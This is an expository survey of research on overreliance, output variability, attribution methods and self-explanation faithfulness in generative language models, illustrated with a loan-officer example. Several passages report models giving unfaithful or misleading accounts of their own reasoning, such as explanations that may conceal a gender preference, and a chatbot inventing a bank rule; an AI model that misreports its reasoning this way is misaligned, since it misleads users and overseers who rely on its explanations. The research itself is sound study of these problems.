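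It is often hard to tell whether a prediction was correct, because acting on it can change the outcome. If a nurse responds to a sepsis alert and the patient stays well, the alert may have been false or the treatment may have worked. Similarly, once the bank refuses Ana the loan, it never learns whether she would have repaid it.

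## Where generated output departs from a classifier's label

The bank's classifier gave Ana's application one of two labels, and would give the same application the same label tomorrow. Suppose the loan officer instead pastes the application into a chatbot and asks for an assessment. The three-paragraph reply weighs Ana's income against her debt and suggests a smaller loan, but it also cites a bank rule that doesn't exist.

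Ibrahim and colleagues argue that output like this complicates the traditional ways of measuring overreliance. Raza, Qureshi and colleagues (2025), in *Who is Responsible?*, likewise list open-ended output and randomness among the challenges that predictive systems did not pose. Spelled out, the argument that methods built for classifiers will not transfer has six premises:

1. The possible outputs do not form a short list, so people have no single boundary to learn.
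2. The same input can produce different outputs.
3. Many outputs are only partly right, or have no single right answer to match.
4. People use these systems over many turns, so there is no one moment when they accept or reject the advice.
5. Inputs and outputs mix text, images and sound, so it is unclear which parts an attribution should score.
6. The explanation is often more text from the system that needs explaining.

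All six are true of some systems, but they threaten different methods.

### No short list of outputs

The officer could learn the bank's decision boundary because it separates only two labels. A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens can produce $50{,}000^{10}$, or about $10^{47}$, different ten-token texts. Nearly all are gibberish, but one question can still have too many sensible answers to list. In *Ask Again*, Busch-Geertsema, Selby and Vollmer (2026) asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity 200 questions, repeating each one 50 times per system in each of two countries. One system named 105 different items over 50 runs of a question about board games.

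The best reply is that people often use language models as classifiers. The officer could ask the chatbot for one word, "repay" or "default", and test it much as the bank tests its classifier. For example, the models in *Comparing Large Language Models on Scrum Certification-Style Questions* (2026) answered exam questions about Scrum, a project management method, and their accuracy varied by no more than 1.6 percentage points between runs.

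Researchers can ask a yes-or-no question about each longer output, such as whether a chatbot's assessment recommends a loan or whether a generated program passes its tests. The answers create a boundary between two groups of outputs, but only for the property in question. A loan officer who can predict when the chatbot will recommend a loan may still not expect it to invent a lending rule.

The idea of an error boundary applies to generated output better than that of a decision boundary, because it does not depend on a list of labels. The workers in Bansal and colleagues' assembly-line game learned which objects the AI, Marvin, got wrong. A chatbot's users could similarly learn that it fails on long sums, for example, as long as someone can check its answers. People may therefore be able to learn where a system fails at a particular task, even though nobody can learn one decision boundary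 for everything it writes.

### The same prompt, different outputs

When Busch-Geertsema and colleagues compared two responses from the same system to the same question, the first item listed differed 32% of the time. On average, 60% of the items on either list appeared on both. The researchers studied the products as users see them, including any web search, so they can't say how much of this variation comes from the language model's random draws.

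Open-ended analysis can vary even more. *Same Feedback, Different Answer* (2026) describes an experiment in which models repeatedly looked for themes in the same customer feedback. Theme turnover, where 0 means the themes never change, was 0.616 for Claude Fable 5, 0.706 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.877 for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. For Fable, it rose from 0.552 with 100 pieces of feedback to 0.726 with 5,000.

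Factual answers can be much steadier. According to *Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash* (2026), both models' answers stayed highly consistent in meaning when researchers asked each of 15 questions about H5N1 bird flu 30 times. Busch-Geertsema and colleagues also found that objective questions produced steadier lists than subjective ones. But in their study, a question's topic was almost no help in predicting how much the answers would vary, so users may find it hard to guess which answers would change if they asked again.

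In *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024) ran five models ten times on eight multiple-choice tasks to measure how much their output varies at temperature zero. The table shows the share of questions on which GPT-4o, one of the stronger models at the time, repeated itself in all ten runs.

| Task | Same wording | Same answer |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the funniest change to a film or band name | 0% | 95% |
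| Working out the order of three objects | 37% | nearly 100% |
| Professional accounting | 5% | 67% |
| College mathematics | 0% | 50% |

A change of wording may not matter to a reader, but on the college mathematics questions the answer itself changed half the time. The effect was smaller in *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026), where a second run at temperature zero changed between 1.2% and 2.3% of school maths answers from right to wrong or the reverse.

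*M-GATE* (2026) attributes the variation that remains at temperature zero to near ties, where the model is almost equally inclined towards two options. The bank's classifier has the same weakness for an applicant who falls almost exactly on the line, but it makes only one choice per applicant, while a long text gives a model hundreds of chances to diverge. If tiny rounding differences change one token in a thousand, a one-token label changes once in a thousand runs, but a 500-token assessment changes somewhere with probability

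$$1 - 0.999^{500} \approx 39\%$$

Atil and colleagues did find that longer outputs were less stable.

Classifiers also change whenever their developers retrain them. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) likens the variation at temperature zero to the differences researchers had already found between training runs. But the bank knows when it has updated its classifier and can tell the officer. Between updates, the classifier gives identical applicants the same label, whereas a chatbot may treat them differently within the same minute.

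Engineers can also fix the seed, the number that determines the sequence of random draws. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out that a seed controls the draws but not the rounding differences. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes software that controls both but runs about 34% slower on average. *GYROval* (2026) reports that hosted services do not guarantee repeatable output.

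Researchers can run an experiment without a fixed seed by saving one output and showing it to every participant. But both a fixed seed and a saved output hide how much the answer varies between runs, which people may need to know. Suppose the chatbot answers "repay" for Ana in 60% of runs and "default" in 40%. The officer would see the same answer every time and couldn't tell how often the chatbot gives the other one.

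Studying the distribution of outputs, which *Stochastic CHAOS* favours, is a better solution than forcing the model to repeat itself. In a simulation test, participants could predict how often the chatbot will recommend a loan, instead of whether it will. This takes more runs, sometimes many more. Busch-Geertsema and colleagues tried to identify the item that a system most often put first. With eight runs, they almost always found it if it led the runner-up by at least 40 percentage points. If the lead was 10 points or less, they found it only about half the time with eight runs and about 60% of the time with 25. Experiments are therefore still possible despite the variation, which may hardly matter for short factual answers.

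### Partly right, or a matter of taste

Ibrahim and colleagues mention lawyers who unknowingly filed a court brief with six case citations that a language model had invented. A brief like that can also contain sound arguments, and a careful lawyer would keep those and delete the false citations, which is neither accepting nor rejecting the output as a whole.

Researchers can deal with this by dividing the output into separate claims. Suppose the chatbot's assessment of Ana contains 20 claims, 17 of them true, and the officer keeps 16 of the true ones and two of the false ones. The officer has then accepted 94% of the true claims and rejected a third of the false ones. These figures play the same roles as Schemmer and colleagues' scores for taking and refusing advice, but they don't show what the officer would have written without the chatbot. They also give every claim the same weight, although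 one invented rule could matter more than all the rest. And they miss omissions, because if the assessment never mentions that Ana has just paid off a debt, there is no claim to mark wrong.

Dividing the output doesn't help when people can reasonably disagree about what is good. Ibrahim and colleagues list life choices, creative decisions and ethical judgments as areas without clear benchmarks. Ratings can partly replace a right answer, as they did for the edited summaries in the 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues. But if one judge likes a blunt letter and another a gentle one, an average rating doesn't show whether the officer should have accepted the chatbot's blunt draft.

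Some classifier studies had a mild form of this problem, since people can disagree about whether a film review is positive, but their data sets supplied a label for every case. For advice and creative work, appropriate reliance may have no agreed meaning, which makes the premise one of the strongest of the six. It is much weaker for code, sums and factual claims, where someone can check each part. Variation between runs is also a poor substitute for a right answer because, as Busch-Geertsema and colleagues note, a system can give the same wrong answer every time or vary among several valid ones.

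### No single moment of acceptance

In the judge-advisor procedure, the officer answers, sees the classifier's label and answers again. With a chatbot, the officer might ask for a draft letter to Ana, tell the chatbot to leave out the smaller loan, read its objection, put the loan back and then rewrite the last paragraph by hand. By the third message, the officer's instructions already contain the chatbot's ideas. Schneider (2024), in *Explainable Generative AI (GenXAI)*, treats this kind of interactive adjustment as typical of work with generative systems.

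Researchers can still ask the officer for a verdict on Ana's application before and after the conversation, and treat the whole conversation as the advice. They can then apply all the scores based on a first and a final answer to the loan decision, though these scores can't show which message changed the officer's mind.

A harder problem is that participants no longer get the same advice. If the chatbot has two possible replies at each of five turns, there are $2^5 = 32$ possible conversations, even if everyone asks the same questions. An officer who asks about Ana's debts may get good advice, while one who asks only about her income gets bad advice. The quality of the advice then depends partly on the person receiving it, so a score for refusing bad advice no longer compares people on equal terms. Researchers could script the replies, but a scripted chatbot can't respond properly to an unexpected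 question.

The premise causes few problems when a conversation ends in a decision that someone can mark as right or wrong. But when the officer and the chatbot write a letter together, there may be no earlier answer to compare it with, and the judge-advisor scores do not apply.

### Turning text into a number

Generated text poses a technical problem for feature attribution. LIME removes parts of the input and measures how a number changes in response. For a classifier, that number is the probability of its label, but a paragraph of text doesn't supply one.

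Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, solve this with functions that turn text into a number, which they call scalarizers. Their method, MExGen, scores the parts of a document that a model summarizes or answers questions about. If the model reveals its token probabilities, the scalarizer can measure how likely the original output remains after a change to the input. For an original output of $\ell$ tokens, $y_1$ to $y_\ell$, and an altered input $x$, it calculates

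$$S(x) = \frac{1}{\ell}\sum_{t=1}^{\ell}\log p\,(y_t \mid y_1,\dots,y_{t-1},\,x)$$

If the output is a single token, its log probability is the log probability of a label, so the classifier is a special case. If the system returns only text, without probabilities, MExGen has it generate a new output for each altered input and measures how similar each one is to the original output.

In one example, a model reads two sentences about the singer Beyoncé and answers that she was born and raised in Houston. MExGen removes parts of the passage and asks again where she was born:

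| What the model still sees | New answer | Similarity to the original |
|---|---|---|
| Only the sentence about her professions | "Not in the context" | 0.01 |
| That sentence and "Born and raised in Houston" | "She was born and raised in Houston" | 1.0 |
| That sentence and "Born in Houston" | "She was born in Houston" | 0.4 |

The simplest version of MExGen removes one part at a time and scores each part by the drop in similarity. The whole second sentence would score $1.0 - 0.01 = 0.99$. MExGen then splits the highest-scoring sentences into phrases or words and repeats the process, so it doesn't have to test every word of a long document. Another version, C-LIME, removes a few parts at once and fits a weighted sum, as LIME does. It needs only about five or ten altered inputs per part, whereas LIME uses thousands by default.

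This conversion loses the distinction between an answer's wording and its correctness. In the last row of the table, the score fell to 0.4 when "and raised" disappeared, although "She was born in Houston" still answers the question correctly. Averaging over a long text can also obscure the part that a user cares about. If the invented rule takes up 20 of the 400 tokens in Ana's assessment, it accounts for only 5% of the terms in the average, and the resulting heatmap shows little about where the rule came from.

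The choice of scalarizer also affects the explanation. Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared the rankings that C-LIME produced with different scalarizers for one model's news summaries. The rankings from two text-similarity measures agreed closely, with a rank correlation of 0.91. Rankings based on token probabilities had correlations of only 0.43 to 0.58 with those from the text-based scalarizers. Someone who sees only the heatmap can't tell that another reasonable scalarizer would have highlighted different passages.

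The researchers also showed explanations to 88 machine-learning practitioners. 57% thought that explanations based on a text-similarity measure better reflected how the model had produced its summary, while 35% preferred those based on token probabilities. In the automated tests, token probabilities had been the most robust across different measures of faithfulness. The practitioners did not have to predict an output or find an error, so their preferences can't show whether either explanation would calibrate trust.

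### Comparing distributions of outputs

SMILE is a variant of LIME that measures changes as distances between distributions. Dehghani, Aslansefat and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Large Language Models with gSMILE*, extend it to generated text. Their method, gSMILE, works as follows:

1. Remove or replace words in the prompt to make a set of altered prompts, for example 32 of them.
2. Run the model on each one.
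3. Measure the distance $\Delta_j$ between the output for altered prompt $j$ and the original output.
4. Give each altered prompt a weight $w_j$, which is larger the closer it is to the original prompt.
5. Choose the word scores $\theta$ that best predict the distances, by minimizing

$$\sum_j w_j\,\bigl(\theta_0 + \theta\cdot z_j - \Delta_j\bigr)^2$$

Here $z_j$ records which of the original words remain in altered prompt $j$, and $\theta_0$ is a constant. A heatmap then displays the scores.

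The distance used is the Wasserstein distance, the least average movement that would turn one distribution into another. Suppose the chatbot suggests lending Ana £10,000 in half its runs and £20,000 in the other half. Without the sentence about her debt, it suggests £20,000 or £30,000 equally often. Moving every suggestion up by £10,000 turns the first distribution into the second, and no other way of doing so has a smaller average movement, so the distance is £10,000.

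Single runs can't show this reliably. If the officer runs each prompt once, there is a one-in-four chance that both answers are £20,000 and the debt seems not to matter. Two runs of the full prompt will differ by £10,000 half the time, even though the prompt hasn't changed. Comparing whole distributions of answers would separate the effect of a word from ordinary variation.

The formulas in Dehghani and colleagues' paper compare distributions over possible outputs, but their procedure generates only one text per prompt. It then compares the distribution of word meanings in the original prompt's text with that in an altered prompt's text. They discard differences that fail a significance test, but that test seems to check only whether the two texts differ, and two runs of the same prompt might also differ. Properly accounting for variation between runs would take many more outputs. For example,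 running the original prompt and 32 altered prompts 20 times each would produce $33 \times 20 = 660$ outputs.

A distance also has no direction. The attribution for the bank's classifier showed that Ana's income and debt both counted towards "default". A gSMILE score shows only how strongly a word changes the output, so a word that makes the assessment harsher could get the same score as one that makes it kinder.

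For the prompt "What is the meaning of life?", the word scores accounted for about 70% of the variation in distances on each of three models. But the explanations changed when the researchers added a meaningless symbol to the end of ten prompts. On a scale where 1 means identical sets, the overlap between the important words before and after was 0.62 for GPT-3.5, 0.45 for a Llama model and 0.44 for Claude 2.1.

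Dehghani and colleagues report that their explanations are faithful. Their evidence is a correlation of 0.994 between models' benchmark accuracy and how well the heatmaps matched words the researchers considered important. This correlation comes from only three models, too few for it to be statistically significant. It also doesn't test whether the highlighted words influenced the outputs. A model could respond to words that people would consider unimportant, and a faithful heatmap would have to highlight those words.

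Both methods can attribute generated text, so the lack of a label is no longer a technical barrier. They explain a chosen measure of change in the text, and researchers still need user studies to establish whether that information helps anyone.

### Words, images and hidden inputs

*Addressing Explainability of Generative AI using SMILE* (Dehghani, 2025) applies the same approach to systems that edit a photograph according to an instruction such as "Transform the weather to make it snowing". The method removes words from the instruction and keeps the photograph the same. A separate model converts each edited image into a list of numbers that represents its content, so two snowy scenes can count as similar even if their pixels differ.

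The resulting heatmap scores only the words. It can show that "snowing" mattered, but not which part of the original photograph led the system to put snow on a roof rather than on a road. Researchers could also score patches of the photograph by greying them out, as Ribeiro and colleagues did for image classifiers. But there is no obvious way to compare patch scores with word scores, since a patch will often score higher simply because it is bigger.

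Some inputs are invisible to the user. Schneider describes chatbots that search the web and add the retrieved text to the prompt before the model answers. If the chatbot found its non-existent bank rule on a website, an attribution over Ana's application alone would miss the source. Computing a complete attribution requires access to everything the model receives, which the maker of a commercial chatbot may not provide.

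These are practical obstacles for attribution methods, and researchers have to solve them again for each kind of input. They matter less for user studies in general, because people can judge whether an edited photograph shows snow, or predict whether it will, without anyone deciding how to divide the image into parts.

### When the system explains itself

If the officer asks the chatbot why it suggested a smaller loan, its reply is a self-explanation. Unlike a LIME explanation, which comes from a separate calculation on the classifier's outputs, a self-explanation comes from the same process as the answer, so it may cite another rule that doesn't exist, and it may change if the officer asks again.

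Monteiro Paes and colleagues tested a simple kind of self-explanation. They asked two language models to rank the parts of a news article by their importance to the summary each model had just written. They then removed the top-ranked parts, up to 20% of the text, and measured how far the output moved from the original summary. A larger change means the ranking found parts that mattered more. For Granite-3.3, a small model, the self-explanations scored 9.5 on one set of articles and MExGen scored 18.9, with changes measured by token probabilities. For the much larger DeepSeek-V3, the scores on another set were closer, at 13.5 and 14.1, with changes measured by text similarity.

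MExGen had an advantage in this comparison because it calculated its scores with the same scalarizer the researchers used to judge the result. The models also only ranked passages, whereas chatbots usually explain themselves in a paragraph of reasons. Still, the test shows that a model's ranking of what influenced its output can be plausible but less accurate than an outside calculation.

By Fok and Weld's verification argument, even an unfaithful explanation can help people check an answer. If a chatbot cites a rule by number, the user can look it up and find that it doesn't exist. Classifier explanations weren't always reliable either, since some heatmaps highlighted a hospital tag that the model did not use.

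So the officer should not treat a self-explanation as a record of how the chatbot reached its answer. Researchers can still test the explanation, even though a model wrote it, with the same kind of simulation test that Hase and Bansal used on LIME.

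## Experiments that ask people to predict a generative model

Simulation tests transfer most easily to language models when the model must answer yes or no, because people then have only two possible answers to predict, as they do with many classifiers. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) used such questions in *Do Models Explain Themselves?* to test models' explanations of their own answers. In one example, GPT-4 says it is hard to get a bacon, lettuce and tomato sandwich in Casablanca and explains that Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people don't commonly eat pork. Anyone relying on that explanation would expect GPT-4 to answer "yes" when asked whether pork belly is also hard to find there, but it answered "no".

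### Precision and generality

The test has four steps:

1. The model answers a question and explains its answer.
2. Language models write ten related questions.
3. Three people read the explanation and decide which answer to each new question follows from it. The researchers drop questions where no answer follows.
4. The model answers the remaining questions.

Precision is the share of the remaining questions on which the model gives the answer that people inferred. If $C^*$ is the set of remaining questions, $h(x')$ the inferred answer to question $x'$, and $M(x')$ the model's actual answer, then

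$$\text{precision} = \frac{1}{|C^*|}\sum_{x' \in C^*} \mathbf{1}\,[\,h(x') = M(x')\,]$$

Generality measures how varied those questions are. An explanation about people who avoid pork applies to a narrower range of questions than one about people who avoid all meat. With $\alpha$ as a score for how similar two questions are,

$$\text{generality} = 1 - \text{average of } \alpha(x', x'') \text{ over all pairs in } C^*$$

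Precision was about 77% for GPT-3.5 and between 81% and 84% for GPT-4. The test can detect a bad explanation, since precision fell from 83% to 38% when the researchers made a model argue for the answer it had rejected. Precision was almost uncorrelated (about 0.02) with how plausible people found an explanation, which fits what Hase and Bansal found about ratings.

These figures don't show that the explanations helped anyone, because Chen, Zhong and colleagues left out the no-explanation control that Hase and Bansal had introduced. The models answered 76% of the original questions correctly, so people who knew the right answers might have predicted the models' answers almost as well without explanations. Participants also had to give whatever answer followed from the explanation, even if they doubted that the model would give it. Precision therefore measures whether a model behaves as its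 explanation implies, which is closer to faithfulness than to a person's ability to predict the model.

### Predicting a set of summaries

Nobody can predict a whole summary word for word, but an explanation may narrow down what it will contain. Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, therefore treat the prediction as a set of possible outputs. They split the explanation $e$ into atomic units, which are separate pieces of information, and assume that a person expects every unit that is also in the new input $x'$ to appear in the output $o$:

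$$h(x') = \{\,o : \text{every unit in both } e \text{ and } x' \text{ is also in } o\,\}$$

A new input counts as usable only if it contains all the units. For usable inputs,

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{units of } e \text{ that appear in the new output}}{\text{units of } e}$$

Suppose a model summarizes a news story and generates an explanation that a summary should give the main event, the people involved, a number and a quotation. The new input is an article about the opening ceremony of the Paris Olympics, and the model writes, "Athletes from about 200 countries sailed down the Seine as Paris opened the Games."

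| Unit of the explanation | In the article | In the summary |
|---|---|---|
| Main event | yes | yes |
| People involved | yes | yes |
| A figure | yes | yes |
| A quotation | yes | no |

The article is usable, and precision is 3/4. Strictly speaking, the prediction failed, because every summary in the predicted set has a quotation, but the score gives partial credit. If every explanation had four units and each went missing independently, a precision of 0.81 would mean that the whole prediction came true only $0.81^4 \approx 43\%$ of the time.

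The researchers applied the method to GPT-4 Turbo's news summaries and its answers to patients' medical questions. Students checked which units appeared in the inputs and outputs. The model generated its explanation either before the output, as step-by-step reasoning, or after it.

| Task | Explanation | Precision | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | before | 0.81 | 0.52 |
| News summaries | after | 0.89 | 0.49 |
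| Medical suggestions | before | 0.51 | 0.20 |
| Medical suggestions | after | 0.59 | 0.26 |

Limpijankit and colleagues suggest that models explain themselves better on tasks that depend on a skill, such as summarizing, than on tasks that depend on stored knowledge. But the medical half of the experiment had two problems. Only 52 of the 90 medical test cases were usable, compared with 74 of 76 for news, and GPT-4 Turbo correctly split only 57% of the medical explanations into units, compared with 96% of the news explanations.

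As a check, the researchers gave the model its original explanation and had it write new outputs. Precision rose to 1.00, so they attribute the low medical scores to the model's behaviour rather than to the scoring. The check doesn't show that a sensible person would have expected the original advice to still apply. In one of their examples, a user has chest pain during exercise, and a model might suggest warming up and training less hard. If the user adds that they recently started taking a high-caffeine supplement, the model might instead tell them to stop taking it. Many people would foresee that change, but the score would count it as a failure of the explanation.

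A summary that contains the predicted units is also much weaker evidence that people can predict the model than a label that matches their prediction. Someone who guesses between "yes" and "no" is right half the time, so a precision of 80% can be compared with 50%. Summaries have no such baseline. Almost any competent news summary mentions the main event, so a different model's summary might score just as well, and copying the entire article would score 1.00. A summary could also contain all four units and a false claim.

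The students marked which units appeared in the finished output, without predicting them beforehand. The formula supplied the expectations that a reader was assumed to have. The results show how consistently GPT-4 Turbo followed its own explanations, but not whether reading those explanations helped people anticipate its summaries.

Chen, Zhong and colleagues had foreseen the difficulty with generated text and suggested instead that people pick the model's real output from among fakes. With three fakes, guessing would succeed 25% of the time, which restores a baseline. But the result would depend on the fakes, because if they were badly written, people could pick out the real summary without knowing anything about the model.

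Experiments can also ask for predictions about particular properties of the output. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), the predictors, all language models, judged yes-or-no claims about how a model would respond to altered versions of open-ended prompts. They did this with and without the model's explanation. Ordinary self-explanations did not improve the predictions. After the researchers trained the models being predicted to explain themselves, the explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because the explanations were specific, confident and often wrong. The experiment shows that the design works for open-ended text, but not how well people would predict.

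### How the choice of questions changes the result

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, compared people's predictions with and without a model's explanation, which the earlier studies had not done. They showed 28 volunteers a yes-or-no question and GPT-4's answer, and asked them to predict its answer to an altered question. The volunteers then predicted again after seeing GPT-4's explanation of its original answer.

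The researchers altered the questions in seven ways. Three language models each wrote a set of new questions, and the other four sets followed fixed rules. For example, changing a quantifier turned "Do all birds fly?" into "Do some birds fly?" The table shows how often people correctly predicted GPT-4's answers to 100 questions of each type.

| Altered question | Without explanation | With explanation |
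|---|---|---|
| Written by GPT-3.5 | 56% | 54% |
| Written by GPT-4 | 46% | 47% |
| Written by Llama 3.3 | 58% | 58% |
| Changed assumption | 36% | 40% |
| Added context | 76% | 82% |
| Replaced term | 76% | 80% |
| Changed quantifier | 82% | 84% |
| All types | 61.4% | 63.4% |

People's accuracy rose by only two percentage points overall, or about 15 more correct predictions in 700, although the paper's abstract describes the improvement as consistent. Even the largest gain, six answers in 100, could be due to chance. Practice may also have contributed, because the volunteers always predicted without the explanation first. The explanations raised their average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale but barely improved their accuracy, which is the opposite of what trust calibration requires.

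Accuracy depended far more on the type of question than on the explanation. Without explanations, it ranged from 36% to 82% across question types. With explanations, it was six points higher on questions with added context and two points lower on GPT-3.5's questions, so whether a study finds a gain or a loss can depend on which questions it uses.

The volunteers' written reasons suggest that explanations helped when they contained a rule that also covered the new question. When the new question was nearly a paraphrase of the old one, people could predict the same answer without help. In other cases, people relied on a detail that didn't determine the answer. One volunteer noted that an explanation had compared mail carriers with more dangerous jobs, and concluded that the model would call police work dangerous. The researchers give this as an example of people switching from a correct prediction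 to a wrong one.

Hong and Roth also gave the task to two language models. Explanations raised the weaker model's accuracy by about 30 points and the stronger model's by about 15, so neither result would have been a good estimate of the two-point gain among people. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) report in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* that language models used in place of people seem mostly to solve the task themselves and make little use of the explanation, which is another reason for caution.

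Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, object to how earlier researchers chose their test questions. Changing one detail at a time can miss how details interact, and freely invented changes can produce impossible cases, such as a patient whose symptoms contradict each other. A new question that is too far from the original tests something the explanation doesn't cover. Suppose a model answers that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea, and gives as its explanation that the hummingbird weighs two grams and the pea one. Predicting whether it will also answer that a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill requires knowing its estimate of the bill's weight.

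Their solution was to pair real records, such as two patients who differ in at most two features. They tested 18 models, including members of the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, on 7,000 pairs. To compare cases of different difficulty, they divided the gain by the largest gain possible:

$$\text{normalized gain} = \frac{\text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}$$

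Self-explanations closed between 11% and 37% of the gap. They helped more than explanations from other models that had given the same answer, even stronger models, so they seem to contain some information that an outsider lacks. But for each model, between about 5% and 15% of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning that every predictor that read them was wrong. The predictors were again language models. By the same formula, the people in Hong and Roth's experiment closed about 5% of the gap, although the tasks were different.

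The models in this study gave one of two answers about a table of features, as the bank's classifier does, so the results don't show that self-explanations help people predict longer texts. The researchers also ran each model only once per input. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that a single run isn't enough to determine whether a self-explanation is faithful. If a model answers "yes" in 80% of runs, even someone who understands it perfectly can predict a single answer correctly only 80% of the time.

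In one of the misleading cases, GPT-5.2 had to choose between driving on, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It drove on, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved. Its explanation may have concealed a preference about gender, or the model may have been so close to undecided that either answer could come up. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same question, which makes chance less likely, but only repeated runs of both versions could distinguish the two possibilities.

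### Attributions against self-written reasons

Simulation tests can also compare self-explanations with feature attributions if both are in words. In their other 2026 study, *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth used MExGen, the attribution method for generated text, to find the parts of a passage that most influenced a model's answer to a question about it. They listed these parts after a fixed sentence, such as "The model mainly relies on the following sentences". A language model then predicted the answer to another question about the same passage. The table gives the average gain over predictions made without an explanation, for three small models and 1,204 question pairs.

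| Explanation | Gain in exactly correct predictions (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The model's step-by-step reasoning | 21.5 |
| Attribution: most important sentence | 13.8 |
| Attribution: sentence and key words | 8.6 |
| The model's reasons, given after the answer | 3.5 |
| Attribution, rewritten in fluent prose | 2.1 |
| Attribution: key words only | −0.3 |

Neither attributions nor a model's own explanations are better in general. Quoting an influential sentence helped people predict the model more than the reasons the model gave afterwards, but less than its step-by-step reasoning. Rewriting the attributions in fluent prose removed most of their benefit.

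Much of the benefit of step-by-step reasoning was not specific to the model that produced it. The Llama model's reasoning improved predictions of its own answers by 24 points, and predictions of the other two models' answers by an average of 18. Reasoning that helps this much with other models must largely be helping the predictor answer questions about the passage. Hase and Bansal had chosen their test cases to avoid this problem. The small gains among the 28 volunteers also suggest that people might not benefit as much as the language model did.

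### Generalizing from one answer to other tasks

People can learn an AI's error boundary on one task, as in the assembly-line game, but they use a chatbot for too many tasks to learn a separate boundary for each. They see it do well or badly at something and guess what else it can do. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, call this the human generalization function. They write it as

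$$b(x \mid x', f)$$

which is a person's belief that model $f$ will answer question $x$ correctly, after seeing how it answered a different question $x'$. The function takes the place of a boundary that people have learned. It concerns only whether an answer will be right, so nobody has to predict the wording.

The researchers asked people online how likely a language model was to get a question right, showed them how a model had answered a different question, and then asked about the first question again. They collected 18,972 examples covering 79 tasks, from chemistry to moral philosophy. For most random pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimates. For instance, a model's answer about a television sitcom had little effect on how well they expected it to do arithmetic.

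When people did change their minds, the changes were fairly regular, and a small language model trained on the responses could predict which pairs of questions would change someone's belief. Its predicted chance of a change averaged 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. People became much less confident that the model being judged could answer harder questions after it failed an easy one, but their confidence rose little when it got the easy one right.

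These habits can make a more capable model riskier to use. In an example from the paper, two models are perfect at arithmetic. Model A can do nothing else, while model B can also do multivariable calculus but fails at single-variable calculus, which most students learn first. Suppose there are ten questions of each type. If users of model A give it only arithmetic, it gets 10 out of 10 right. If users of model B assume it can do all mathematics, it gets 20 out of 30. Model B answers more questions correctly, but a third of its answers are wrong, which its users don't expect.

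Vafa and colleagues then compared eight models with the beliefs their trained model predicted people would hold. When right and wrong answers counted equally, GPT-4 matched the predicted beliefs best. When people needed to be 99% sure before using a model, GPT-4 came last with a score of 0.379, and Alpaca, a much weaker model, came first with 0.392.

They conclude that larger models can create false confidence when mistakes have serious consequences. But this difference is small and comes from predicted beliefs about 500 sampled pairs of questions. At the 99% threshold, a wrong answer has 99 times the weight of a right one, so the score almost entirely measures how much people, on average, would have doubted the model on questions it got wrong. Making fewer mistakes does not improve a model's score. The result means that people would have doubted GPT-4 slightly less when it was wrong, not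 that GPT-4 would have been wrong more often.

People might generalize badly because they treat a language model like a person. In a smaller test with 585 pairs of chemistry and logic questions, respondents judged both people and language models without knowing which was which. Their beliefs were better calibrated for the people. Earlier, *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expect an AI's abilities to be correlated, even after seeing evidence that they aren't. *Large Language Models* (2024) gives examples of such expectations failing. A model may answer a multiple-choice question correctly but miss it when the options are reordered, or write a program correctly only if the count starts at zero.

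Researchers can predict a model's performance better from measurements than from such intuitions. Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026) describes an "ability profile" of a model's strengths and weaknesses that predicts whether the model will succeed at unseen tasks. Its predictions could serve as a standard for judging how well people generalize on their own.

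### Projecting human difficulty and human tastes

In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) used 414 school mathematics problems to test whether people assume that what is hard for humans is hard for AI. ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, solved 82% of the problems and people solved 67%, but the problems that people found hard were no harder for ChatGPT. Participants still expected it to do worse on them. For every ten-point rise in the share of people who failed a problem, participants lowered their estimate of ChatGPT's chances of solving it by about three points, and of a human's chances by six or seven. They also lost more confidence in ChatGPT when it failed an easy problem than when it failed a hard one.

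Experience did not fully correct this. In another experiment, participants chose 60 times between handing a problem to a human or to an AI, and saw after each choice whether it had succeeded. The best policy was to use the AI only for problems that humans find hard. When the AI had a name and appeared to type its answers, 34% of participants ended up using it for everything, compared with 15% when the researchers presented it as a "black box". Each group had fewer than 60 people, but the difference was statistically significant.

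The same approach works for open-ended answers. Dreyfuss and Raux showed 905 current or expecting parents real conversations in which a parenting chatbot had misunderstood the question. The answers were equally useless, but some misunderstandings were more human than others. If someone asks which brand of car seat to buy, for example, advice on where to install one is a more natural mistake than a recommendation for baby food. Participants who saw the stranger mistakes lost more trust, and 39% of them chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles, compared with 49% of those who saw the more natural mistakes. Dreyfuss and Raux consider this an overreaction because the chatbot was accurate in most conversations. Strange mistakes are uninformative for some systems but not others, and users who have seen only a few answers can't easily tell which kind they are using.

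A prediction test can use questions that have no right answer. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, He, Shorrer and Xia (2025) had people make economic choices, such as between a safe payment and a risky one, or between a payment now and a larger one later. They then predicted what GPT-4o would choose on behalf of a human user, and earned a bonus if they came close to its average choice. Using an average avoids relying on a single run, and using GPT-4o's actual choices means nobody has to decide which choice is correct.

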